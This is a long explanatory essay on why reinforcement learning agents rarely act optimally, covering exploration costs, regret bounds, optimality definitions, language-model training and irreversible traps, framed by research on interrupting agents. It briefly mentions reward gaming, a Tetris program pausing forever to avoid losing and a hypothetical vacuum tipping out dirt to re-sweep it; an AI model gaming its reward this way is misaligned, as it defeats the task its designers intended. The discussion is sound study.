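# Why reinforcement learning agents rarely act optimally at all times, and what follows for interrupting and deploying them

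## What a learning agent does and what counts as optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games or steer robots, and it suits tasks where nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance but somebody can score it. But the program has to act before it has found out which actions are good. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, makes this the first premise of its argument about stop buttons. The paper states that learning agents in a complex environment like the real world are "unlikely to behave optimally all the time", so a human operator may sometimes have to step in.

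The claim that reinforcement learning agents rarely act optimally at all times is modest. It holds even for an agent that picks the best action 999 times in a thousand, or one that errs only in its first week. Orseau and Armstrong don't prove it; they treat it as common ground and go on to discuss the button for interrupting an agent. The claim's strength depends on which definition of "optimally" is used. The field has several technical definitions, and an agent can meet one while failing another.

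### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. The *agent* is the program that drives it. Once a minute, the agent observes which room the robot is in (the *state*) and chooses an *action*. In the hall, it can sweep, which picks up 1 gram of dirt, or cross to the kitchen, which picks up none. In the kitchen, it can sweep, which picks up 3 grams, or cross back, which picks up none. The *reward* is the number of grams picked up. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "sweep wherever you are" or "flip a coin in the hall, always sweep in the kitchen".

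To compare policies we need a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is *discounting*: a reward that arrives k minutes from now counts γᵏ times its face value, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The *value* of a state s under a policy π is then the average, over whatever chance is involved, of the discounted total:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

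With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the hall and sweeps there forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that crosses first and then sweeps the kitchen forever collects nothing in the first minute, but its total is 27. Crossing is therefore the optimal action in the hall, although sweeping there would collect more in that minute. The optimal action depends on γ as well as on the flat. With γ below 1/3, the kitchen's three grams a minute are discounted too heavily to make up for the minute spent crossing, so the optimal robot stays in the hall.

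This task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The version above has this property because it assumes that the children dirty the kitchen as fast as the robot cleans it, but the property is easy to lose. If the kitchen gets cleaner as the robot sweeps, the next minute's reward also depends on how much the robot has already swept, and the designer has to add the remaining dirt to the state. Much of the theory on optimality drops the Markov assumption and lets the next observation depend on the entire history of the interaction.

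### Two ways to learn from one minute

We could work out 10 and 27 because we knew the flat. A learning agent starts without that knowledge, and a common remedy is a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, which the agent corrects after every step. Two standard rules for the correction are Q-learning,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

and Sarsa,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ].

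Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. That evidence is the expression in square brackets: the reward just received, plus a discounted estimate of everything still to come. The rules differ only in that last part. In Q-learning the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′, so the rule plugs in the highest estimate on offer. In Sarsa a′ is the action that the agent really takes next. (The name strings together state, action, reward, state, action.)

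The two rules agree as long as the agent always takes its highest-rated action, but they differ when it *explores* by taking an action that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise.

Suppose the robot's table holds 10 for crossing from the hall to the kitchen, 20 for sweeping the kitchen and 8 for crossing back, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot crosses to the kitchen, receives no reward, and then explores by crossing back. Under Q-learning, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the estimate for crossing to the kitchen rises from 10 to 14. Under Sarsa, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the same estimate falls from 10 to 8.6.

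Both numbers are valid, but they estimate different things. The Q-learning update scores the crossing as if the robot will act as well as it can from then on, even if it won't. This makes Q-learning *off-policy*, which means the robot learns about one policy while following another. The Sarsa update is *on-policy* because it scores the crossing given how the robot actually behaves, including its random detours. If the robot never stops exploring, more practice won't close the gap. For a robot that always picks the worse action one minute in ten, the Sarsa estimate for crossing to the kitchen settles at about 22, which is what the robot will actually earn, while the Q-learning estimate settles at 27, which is what it would earn if it stopped exploring.

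Orseau and Armstrong list conditions under which both rules converge to the optimal policy. The MDP must be finite, with bounded rewards, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A flat with an open stairwell fails this condition if the robot can fall down the stairs and not get back up. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is unbounded, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its rate of exploring falls to zero. Even under these conditions, the policy is guaranteed to be optimal only in the limit of infinitely many steps, which no actual robot reaches.

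### Four meanings of "optimal"

A task even smaller than the flat is enough to distinguish the meanings. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a "two-armed bandit", a problem with one state and two actions, named after slot machines. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and action 0 gives the same reward with probability 1/3. Otherwise the reward is 0. Always choosing action 1 is optimal, and each choice of action 0 reduces the expected reward by 1/3.

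**Optimal in the true environment from the first step.** The agent must choose action 1 every time. A program that can only output "1" meets this standard, but only by luck, since it would always be wrong on a machine with the two payout rates swapped. No policy is optimal on both machines, because the agent must make its first choice before it has any evidence, and flipping a coin would make it wrong half the time on each. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, rejects this standard for learners because no policy is optimal in every environment it might face. If "optimally" means this, Orseau and Armstrong's premise is close to a truism, since it holds for any agent that faces real uncertainty and is not lucky.

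A **Bayes-optimal** agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in, updates those probabilities as results come in, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value given its current beliefs. Suppose the prior is fifty-fifty between the true machine and its mirror image. Each result doubles the odds in favour of one machine or the other. Both actions are equally informative, so the agent loses no information by taking the one that looks better. It still favours the wrong action with probability 1/3 after the first result and 7/27, about 26%, after three. Over an unlimited run, if it breaks ties by coin flip, it makes 4.5 wrong choices and loses 1.5 rewards on average.

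Each of those wrong choices was the best available given what the agent had seen. An action can therefore be sensible given the agent's information but suboptimal when judged by the facts.

The error can also be permanent, as Leike shows with a family of bandits. In one of them, a familiar button gives a reward of 0.95 every time. Of ten untested buttons, one gives 1 every time and the other nine give nothing, and to the agent each is equally likely to be the good one. With γ = 0.9, trying one of the ten has a 1-in-10 chance of gaining 0.05 per press from then on, worth 0.05 in expectation after discounting. It also has a 9-in-10 chance of losing 0.95 on that press, an expected loss of about 0.86. So the Bayes-optimal agent presses the familiar button forever and never finds the better one. I think most people would do the same, but it is not the optimal policy in the true environment.

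How well a Bayes-optimal agent actually performs also depends on its prior. If the agent in the two-action task starts out 99% sure that it faces the mirror-image machine, it needs a net lead of seven results in favour of the truth before it switches to action 1. This takes 21 steps on average, and every choice until then is both wrong and Bayes-optimal. Leike proves a more extreme result for agents that consider all computable environments. Under one prior, any departure from some arbitrary habit very probably leads to zero reward forever. The Bayes-optimal agent then keeps to the habit as long as the habit's expected payoff doesn't fall too close to zero, so it never finds out that the prior was wrong about departing from it.

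**Low regret.** *Regret* is the reward that a learner gives up compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. Over m steps, with no discounting,

regret(m) = (highest expected total that any policy could collect in m steps) − (the learner's expected total).

In the two-action task, the regret is a third of the expected number of times the agent chooses action 0. Regret usually counts as low if it is *sublinear*, meaning that it may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal agent with the ten untested buttons doesn't meet this standard, because it loses 0.05 on every press forever. Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, does worse at first. In Leike's calculation, it tries about half of the untested buttons before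 it finds the good one, so it has lost about 5 rewards when the Bayes-optimal agent has lost half of one. Its losses then stop, and it is ahead after roughly a hundred presses, so which agent is better depends on how long it will run.

An agent cannot achieve sublinear regret if a single early mistake can permanently lower its rewards. Leike and colleagues therefore prove sublinear regret only for environments that allow recovery, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016).

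**Asymptotically optimal.** The last standard concerns only what happens in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave it two versions. Write V⋆ for the best value still attainable after the history so far, and Vπ for the value of the agent's own policy from that same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class it might face,

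V⋆ − Vπ → 0 as time goes on,

and *weakly* so if only the running average of V⋆ − Vπ goes to zero. In the two-action task, as Cohen and colleagues spell out, a strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing action 1 must tend to 1. For the weak version it is enough that the fraction of steps on which it chooses action 1 tends to 1.

An agent that has settled on action 1 might still retry action 0 at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By step 10,000 it has made 100 retries, 1% of its choices, and lost about 33 rewards, and the percentage keeps falling. It passes the weak test in this environment, and its regret is sublinear. It fails the strong test because it is certain to choose wrongly at every perfect square, however late. Lattimore and Hutter say that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever,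 ever more rarely. They had in mind agents that do not randomise. If the agent instead retries action 0 with probability 1/√t at step t, it passes the strong test because that probability goes to zero, yet it will still choose action 0 infinitely many times.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent can achieve the strong version in all deterministic computable environments without randomising, whatever computable discounting scheme is used. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must stop making long runs of "down" after some time T. Now take a second environment that is identical up to T, but in which a long enough run of "down" after T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the larger reward. Random exploration gets around this for at least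 one agent, Cohen and colleagues' Inq, which is strongly optimal when the discounting is geometric, as with the γ above.

### Why a guarantee in the limit allows any number of early errors

Asymptotic optimality concerns a limit, so it does not depend on what an agent does in any finite period at the start. Suppose an agent that would learn the two-action task is changed to choose at random for the first million steps before it starts learning. It loses about 167,000 rewards in that time but remains exactly as asymptotically optimal as before, under both versions of the definition. Sublinear regret does not distinguish the two agents either, because a fixed loss divided by an ever larger number of steps also goes to zero.

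A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee would help because it bounds how long learning takes. After a stated number of steps, the agent stays within a stated distance of the optimal value, with a stated probability. Leike doubts that anyone can prove a concrete result of this kind for general environments, because the class of possible environments is too large. He reviews eight notions of optimality and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is non-trivial, independent of the prior, and attainable in general. Bayes-optimality depends on the prior, and sublinear regret requires an environment where the agent can recover from mistakes.

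I think this is the best support for Orseau and Armstrong's premise, better than the general remark that the world is complicated. In the broadest setting, the only standard an agent can provably meet is asymptotic optimality, which places no limit on its behaviour in any given year. An agent can be provably asymptotically optimal and still be doing something harmful when an operator tries to interrupt it.

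Another limitation is that the definition compares the agent with the best policy *from wherever the agent now is*. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal once it is there, because no policy does better from that point.

### Wrong actions and wrong rewards

All of these standards measure how well the agent collects the reward it was built to collect, not whether people chose the right reward. If the vacuum cleaner earned one point per gram picked up and could tip its dustbin out onto the floor, it would be acting optimally if it swept up the same crumbs all day. Orseau and Armstrong mention a real case, a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

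A robot that dawdles in the hall while the kitchen is full of crumbs has the opposite problem. Its reward is fine, but it earns little because it has not yet learned how much reward it can get in the kitchen. More experience should fix this, but would make the crumb-tipping robot worse, since a better learner finds the trick sooner.

Orseau and Armstrong set the second kind of fault aside by assuming that the operator has designed a correct reward for the task. Few people who have tried to write a reward function would readily accept this assumption, but it isolates the errors that come from learning itself, which would remain even if the designers got everything else right. In practice, an operator who sees a robot do something foolish often cannot tell which fault is to blame, and both may well be.

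## Why exploration costs reward

Suppose the designers have chosen the right reward. The agent still has to find out what its actions do, and it pays for that knowledge in reward. The argument has three premises:

1. At the start, the agent does not know its environment.
2. It learns what an action pays mainly by taking it.
3. Some of the actions it has to try pay less than the best one.

If all three premises hold, even a well-built agent will sometimes act worse than it could, because it is learning. But each premise has exceptions, and the size of the loss of reward depends on those exceptions.

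### Knowledge supplied in advance

How much reward an agent loses to exploration depends on what it already knows. In the two-action task, where action 1 gives a reward with probability 2/3 and action 0 with probability 1/3, an agent might know both reward probabilities but not which action has which. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent of this kind, which knows the best average reward and the gap Δ between the two actions. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs. Without such knowledge, an agent's regret keeps growing. The informed agent does better because it knows that 2/3 is the best available rate, so it can recognise that rate when it finds it and stop checking the other action.

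In the two-action task, the upper bound on the loss is about 48 rewards. This bound is loose, since the Bayes-optimal agent with the same knowledge loses only 1.5. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid a loss on the order of 1/Δ, because it still has to learn which action has which reward rate, and this takes longer when the rates are close.

Designers can rarely supply anything so neat, but they can supply demonstrations, a simulator, or pretraining on a lot of recorded data. Cohen and colleagues list many such schemes, including driving agents that practise in simulation and agents that ask for help when their best and worst options look about equally good. They also describe Kosoy's result about a learner that takes an action only after seeing a mentor take it in the same state. In a finite MDP, this learner loses only a finite amount of reward in total, provided the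 mentor always has some chance of picking the best action.

Teaching the agent first therefore avoids much of the lost reward, though partly by shifting the loss elsewhere. The expert driver was once a bad driver, and simulated crashes use computing time instead of wrecking cars. The agent still loses reward finding out whatever the teaching material left out. For example, a vacuum cleaner trained in a simulated flat hasn't learned whether the fringe on this family's rug will jam its brush. Kosoy's proviso about the mentor also matters, because if the demonstrator never crosses to the kitchen, a robot that only copies will sweep the hall for a value of 10 when it could have had 27.

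### Learning about an action without taking it

The agent that lacks only the labels is also an exception to the second premise. Every result from action 1 is also evidence about action 0, so the agent can learn while always taking the action that looks better. In ordinary tasks, the results of one action often give a little evidence about others. For example, a robot that finds crumbs in the kitchen can make a fair guess about whether there are crumbs in the dining room.

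Seeing information about the rewards before each choice can also help an agent, but not always. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* shows that unless this information varies enough from one choice to the next, no policy does better than the best policy without it. Variety plausibly helps because if action 0 looks better on some days and action 1 on others, the agent tries both without having to choose the worse-looking action just to learn about it.

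The third premise fails only in lucky cases. If rewards cannot exceed 1 and an action has always given a reward of 1, the agent has no reason to try others. Otherwise it has to try actions that may turn out worse, because it cannot tell which are better without trying them.

### The least an agent must pay

In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) derived a minimum for how much reward an agent must lose if it starts without knowing which option is best. They described the problem using slot machines, but they considered clinical trials a worthier application, where doctors choose among unproven treatments for one patient after another.

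Their theorem covers every agent whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps, even T^0.01, whatever the true payout rates happen to be. This condition excludes the program that can only output "1", whose regret grows in proportion to T once somebody swaps the rates. For agents that meet the condition, the expected number of times they take a given worse action is, in the long run, at least

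ln T / I

where T is the number of steps. I measures how much evidence one try of the worse action yields, on average, against the hypothesis that it is as good as the best. For rewards of 0 or 1, with payout rate θ for the worse action and θ⋆ for the best,

I = θ ln(θ/θ⋆) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − θ⋆)).

With θ = 1/3 and θ⋆ = 2/3, this gives (1/3) ln(1/2) + (2/3) ln 2, or about 0.231. For 10,000 steps, ln T is about 9.21, so the agent takes the worse action roughly 40 times and loses about 13 rewards. In a clinic, about 40 of 10,000 patients would get the worse drug, and about 13 fewer would recover.

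The logarithm arises because the agent has to allow for the possibility that action 0 really pays slightly more than 2/3 and has merely been unlucky. The probability of enough bad luck to make it look like a 1/3 action shrinks roughly as e^(−0.231n) with the number of tries n. It is about one in ten after 10 tries, one in a hundred after 20, and one in ten thousand after 40. An agent that gives up on action 0 after 10 tries therefore accepts a sizeable risk of being wrong for the remaining 9,990 steps. After 40 tries, the risk is small enough for a run of this length. Each tenfold increase in the run length T requires about ten more tries. Knowing the best rate in advance removes the logarithm because it rules out the possibility that action 0 is better than it looks.

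The figure of 40 is the leading term of a formula for regret as the number of steps goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee a loss of at least 40 by step 10,000. At short horizons the formula can be badly off. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) plots the regret of Thompson sampling against the formula on a task with six actions, which give a reward 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% of the time. At 2,000 steps the formula gives about 124 lost rewards, but an agent that chose at random throughout would have lost only 53.

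Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that attains their bound in the limit. For each action, the agent computes an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest payout rate still plausible given the results so far. The agent normally takes the action with the best average among those it has tried often enough, but it checks the others in rotation and tries any whose upper bound still reaches that average. An action's upper bound rises while the agent isn't trying it, so the agent never permanently rules out any action.

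### Exploring at random

The ε-greedy scheme is much cruder. In the two-action task, an agent that already knows which action is better but acts at random 10% of the time picks the worse action in half of those random steps. Over 10,000 steps, it makes about 500 worse choices and loses 167 rewards. Over a million steps, it makes 50,000 worse choices, whereas the Lai-Robbins formula gives 60.

Designers can shrink ε over time, but they may do so too fast. With ε = 1/t at step t, the agent makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 steps. About five of them fall on the worse-looking action, which is too few to reliably correct a bad estimate from an unlucky start. Cohen and colleagues add that this schedule can fail altogether in environments where some feature appears only at exponentially widening intervals.

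Random single steps also rarely produce a long sequence of particular actions. If reaching a reward takes ten particular choices in a row, each of which looks bad at the time, an ε-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 makes all ten with probability 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion per attempt. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that plans its exploration. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to take a step of an expedition if it expects to learn more from the whole expedition. With a suitable prior there is only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. The paper notes that simpler methods, such as ε-greedy, are enough for asymptotic optimality in MDPs.

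### Worst cases and the square root of time

The logarithmic bound holds the task fixed while T grows. A designer who does not know the task may instead want to know the worst-case regret over T steps. This is on the order of √(BT), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where B is the number of actions, so it grows faster than the logarithmic bound. For example, if two actions differ by only 0.01 in average reward, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, tries. An agent with only 10,000 steps can then do little better than guess, which loses an average of 0.005 per step, or 50 overall. The agent would lose less if the gap were larger, because it would detect the difference sooner, or if the gap were much smaller, because the worse action would be nearly as good.

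Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to MDPs with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that for any learning algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret after T steps is at least

0.015 √(D S A T).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and T the number of steps. D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to travel between. (The theorem needs at least ten states and ten actions, a diameter of at least 20 times the logarithm of S to base A, and at least DSA steps.) The diameter matters because a bad experiment can land the agent in a poor part of the environment, and getting back may take up to D steps on average. In the flat with two rooms, D is 1. With an open stairwell, the agent faces the worse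 problem of mistakes it cannot undo, so D is infinite and the bound no longer applies.

For ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the lower bound on lost reward is about 670. That is less than a thousandth of what an agent could collect at one reward per step, so the lower bound alone is little cause for concern.

The upper bound on regret is weaker. Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all MDPs that are plausible given its observations and acts as if the most rewarding of them were real. With probability 1 − δ, its regret stays below 34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ)). For the same small task, with δ = 0.1, this bound is larger than T, the most that any agent could lose, until about 12 billion steps have passed, which would take some 38 years at ten steps a second. UCRL2 may do far better than this, but over a one-month run the bound doesn't rule out even the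 largest possible loss.

### Walking along a cliff

All these counts assume that a random step loses the same amount of reward wherever the agent takes it. In a standard teaching example, the loss depends on where the agent is. The agent moves on a grid 12 squares wide and four high. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for a step into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again, 13 steps in all.

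An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks one of the four directions at random one step in ten, so on the edge it steps off with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5%. Over ten steps at the edge, its chance of falling is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22.

With a 22% chance of losing 100 points, the agent loses an average of about 22 points per attempt, not counting the extra steps after each fall. A route along the top row takes 17 steps, only four more than the shortest route, and once the agent has left the start, no single random step can take it over the edge.

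Q-learning nevertheless learns the route along the edge, because its estimates leave out the agent's future random steps. Without those steps, the route is safe and is the best one available, but the agent goes on exploring and so keeps falling off.

Sarsa's estimates include the random steps, and on an edge square about one step in forty is fatal. This lowers the estimate for walking the edge by at least 2.5 points per square, which soon outweighs the four extra steps of the detour. Sarsa therefore settles on the longer route through the upper part of the grid. While ε stays at 0.1, it earns more per attempt than Q-learning and would break fewer robots, even though Q-learning's table gives the shortest route. If the designers gradually reduce ε to zero, both methods end up on the shortest route.

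Exploration lowers reward even without a cliff. In a similar grid with a crosswind, a Sarsa agent still averages about 17 steps long after finding the shortest route of 15, because it takes one step in ten at random.

### An agent that explores only when it pays

A Bayes-optimal agent tries a doubtful action only when the knowledge is worth more than the reward it gives up, so an economist might call the lost reward an investment rather than bad behavior. But such an agent can also stop exploring too early and stay wrong permanently, like the one that never tries Leike's ten untested buttons.

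*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) gives a model simple enough to work by hand. A seller offers an item to two customers, one after the other. Each customer values it at 1 with probability λ and otherwise at a lower amount ν. The seller knows ν but not λ. Suppose all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely and ν = 0.52.

Asking 0.52 sells for certain, while asking 1 sells half the time and brings in 0.50 on average. Asking 1 therefore earns slightly less on the first sale, but the seller learns from the customer's response. An acceptance raises the chance that the next customer will pay 1 to 2/3, and after a refusal the seller can fall back on 0.52. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.52 = 1.09, against 1.04 for asking 0.52 twice, so asking 1 first is better. With ν = 0.6, the totals are 1.13 and 1.20, so the seller asks 0.6 both times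 and learns nothing, even if nine customers in ten would have paid 1.

Learning is even harder if the same customer comes back, because they may refuse a high price to hide how much they value the item. Loginova and Taylor find that the seller then often does best with prices that reveal nothing about that value. In that case, even taking an action is a poor way to learn about it.

The mistake can last for ever if the line of customers is endless. In 1974 the economist Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy, with a finite set of prices to choose from, is not in general certain to learn the true demand eventually (recounted by Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, 2010). McLennan found in 1984 that this "incomplete learning" can also occur when the seller may pick any price in a range.

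Harrison and colleagues show how a seller can get stuck at a suboptimal price. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true: at price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. The seller always charges the price that maximises expected income from the next customer, a policy whose variants are common in commercial pricing. If the seller comes to assign the second curve a probability of 2/3, that price is 1. Both curves give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so the outcome doesn't help the seller tell which is true. The seller's belief therefore stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1 for ever, which forgoes about 8% of the attainable income if the first curve is true and 6% if the second is.

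This seller is short-sighted, since the policy ignores the value of information. But McLennan's seller maximises the discounted total over an unlimited future and can still end up at the uninformative price. Policies that avoid such prices find the true curve exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues give two variants of the short-sighted policy that lose only a bounded amount compared with a seller who knew the curve from the start.

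Incomplete learning under an optimal policy depends on discounting. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) state that when the actions are independent and future rewards count for less, there is always some probability that the agent optimally settles on a worse action. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, lists as a myth the claim that learning under an optimal policy is incomplete in general. Under the Gittins index rule, which scores each action by its reward plus the value of what the agent might learn from it, learning is incomplete with discounting and complete without it. Without discounting, even a tiny lasting improvement outweighs any one-off loss of reward from finding it, because the future is unlimited. Most reinforcement learning agents discount, so optimal policies still lead to incomplete learning often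 enough to matter.

The effect does not depend on noise either. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always pays 1/2, while action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never pays, 1/4 to i = 0, 1/12 to i = 1, and ever less to later starting points. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1, never testing action 1 is worth 0.5. One test at the first step, with a return to action 0 if it fails, is worth

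0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent has to explore early on. In general a test beats never testing again if its chance of success is above 1 in 11. After a failure at the first step, the chance that action 1 pays at the next step is still 1 in 9, which is good enough for another try. But a failed test at step 100 leaves only 1 chance in 103 that action 1 will ever pay, and Cohen and colleagues show that the agent then never tests it again. (By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 9 is already enough.) If i is in fact 1,000, the agent goes on collecting half of what it could have had.

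Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that a Bayesian agent can miss the optimum even if it considers only finitely many environments and gives each a positive probability. One solution is their optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in whichever environment allows the highest reward, among those its observations have not ruled out. If the rewards arrive as expected, the agent is already doing as well as possible, and if they don't, it rules out that environment. For ten deterministic environments and γ = 0.9, their theorem implies that the agent falls short of the optimal value by more than 1, on a scale that runs to 10, on at most about 230 steps.

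In Leike's button example, the optimistic agent presses the untested buttons in turn. In the worst case, it tries nine bad buttons before finding the good one, and then needs 171 presses of the good button to make up for the reward it lost. If the agent will run for only 50 presses, the Bayesian agent that never tries the untested buttons is the better choice.

The economist's objection therefore changes the name of the loss but doesn't remove it. An agent that explores loses reward while it learns, and one that doesn't may lose reward for as long as it runs, so Orseau and Armstrong's premise holds in both cases.

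### How language models explore

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models need no separate rule for exploring, because the software draws each token at random according to probabilities the model computes for every possible next token. If a trainer gives the model the same mathematics problem 16 times, it will usually write 16 different solutions. In a common set-up, the trainer scores each solution, for example by checking the final answer. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the better-than-average solutions more likely and those in the others less likely.

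The random draw makes the model explore, as ε does in simpler agents, but it favours tokens the model already rates as plausible. Uniformly random tokens would be useless here, because with a 10% chance of one at each position, only about one 100-token answer in 38,000 would contain none. The convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa also require trying every action in every state, which the model cannot do. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, which never returns to an earlier state as a conversation progresses.

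The training algorithm can reward only solutions that the model samples, so much depends on pretraining on text, which determines which solutions appear in the first place. If the model uses a method in 1% of its attempts, the method will appear in at least one of 16 samples about 15% of the time. If it uses the method in 0.01% of its attempts, the chance is about 0.16%.

Training also tends to reduce the variety of solutions it depends on. As successful solutions become more likely, others become less likely, including sound ones that the model happened not to try. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is 1 bit when two methods are each used 50% of the time and 0.08 bits when the split is 99 to 1. Researchers call a rapid early fall in entropy "entropy collapse". The average score can rise during the collapse, so the loss of variety is easy to miss until the model meets problems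 on which an abandoned method would have done better. The model is then stuck like the seller at a price of 1, except that its training did not calculate whether exploring further was worthwhile.

Trainers can keep a model exploring by drawing more samples per problem, flattening the probabilities before each draw, or adding a small entropy bonus to the reward. Flatter probabilities produce more bad solutions during training, and extra samples take more computing time. Most of the bad solutions harm nobody, because the model is only writing answers for a grader. But if the model operates a real computer or sends messages to real people while it trains, its failed experiments have consequences outside training.

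## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Exploration doesn't help, because the agent can only find out by taking one of the actions, and it can't then reverse the choice.

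*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with exact rewards. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b even once moves the agent to a *trap*, a state it can never leave and where every action gives a reward of 0. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. An agent that takes b first with probability p has an expected regret over T steps of about pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second, so the larger of the two is at least about T/2. No agent can therefore guarantee sublinear regret, even with only two possible environments to tell apart.

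### Assumptions that remove the problem

Most regret bounds hold only where there are no traps. A common assumption is that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) defines this as having a finite diameter D. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves that, in such MDPs, a variant of UCRL2 has regret of at most √(DΓSAT), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

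Suppose the vacuum cleaner can fall down the stairs, and someone carries it back up after a week on average. At one step a minute, the diameter D is 10,080, so the bound is about 100 times what it would be if D were 1.

Another common assumption is that the environment resets after each *episode*, returning the agent to the start, so a disaster ruins one episode at most. Similarly, falling off the cliff in the grid example only sent the agent back to the start.

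Some researchers instead measure regret from the agent's current position, as asymptotic optimality does, which forgives the step into Hell.

After a car crash, no steering or braking can repair the car, and nobody can reset the street to the moment before the impact. Plaut and colleagues add that the car can't make up for the crash, however well it drives afterwards. Resets are harmless in a simulator, but Kosoy is concerned with tasks such as surgery or flying a spaceship, where a simulation may leave out important details. Kosoy also points out that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

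Dropping the reachability assumption causes problems even in environments without dangers. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), if ε is positive, the diameter is 1/ε and the best attainable average reward is 1. If ε is 0, the diameter is infinite and the best attainable average reward is 1/2. An agent that doesn't know ε cannot tell a rare transition from an impossible one. The paper proves that an efficient learner without this knowledge cannot have logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite, because it has to keep trying the impossible transition.

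### An agent that must try everything

Agents can't be expected to achieve sublinear regret in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues prove that even asymptotic optimality, a weaker standard, is dangerous to pursue there.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. They prove that for any event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to reach that outcome. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

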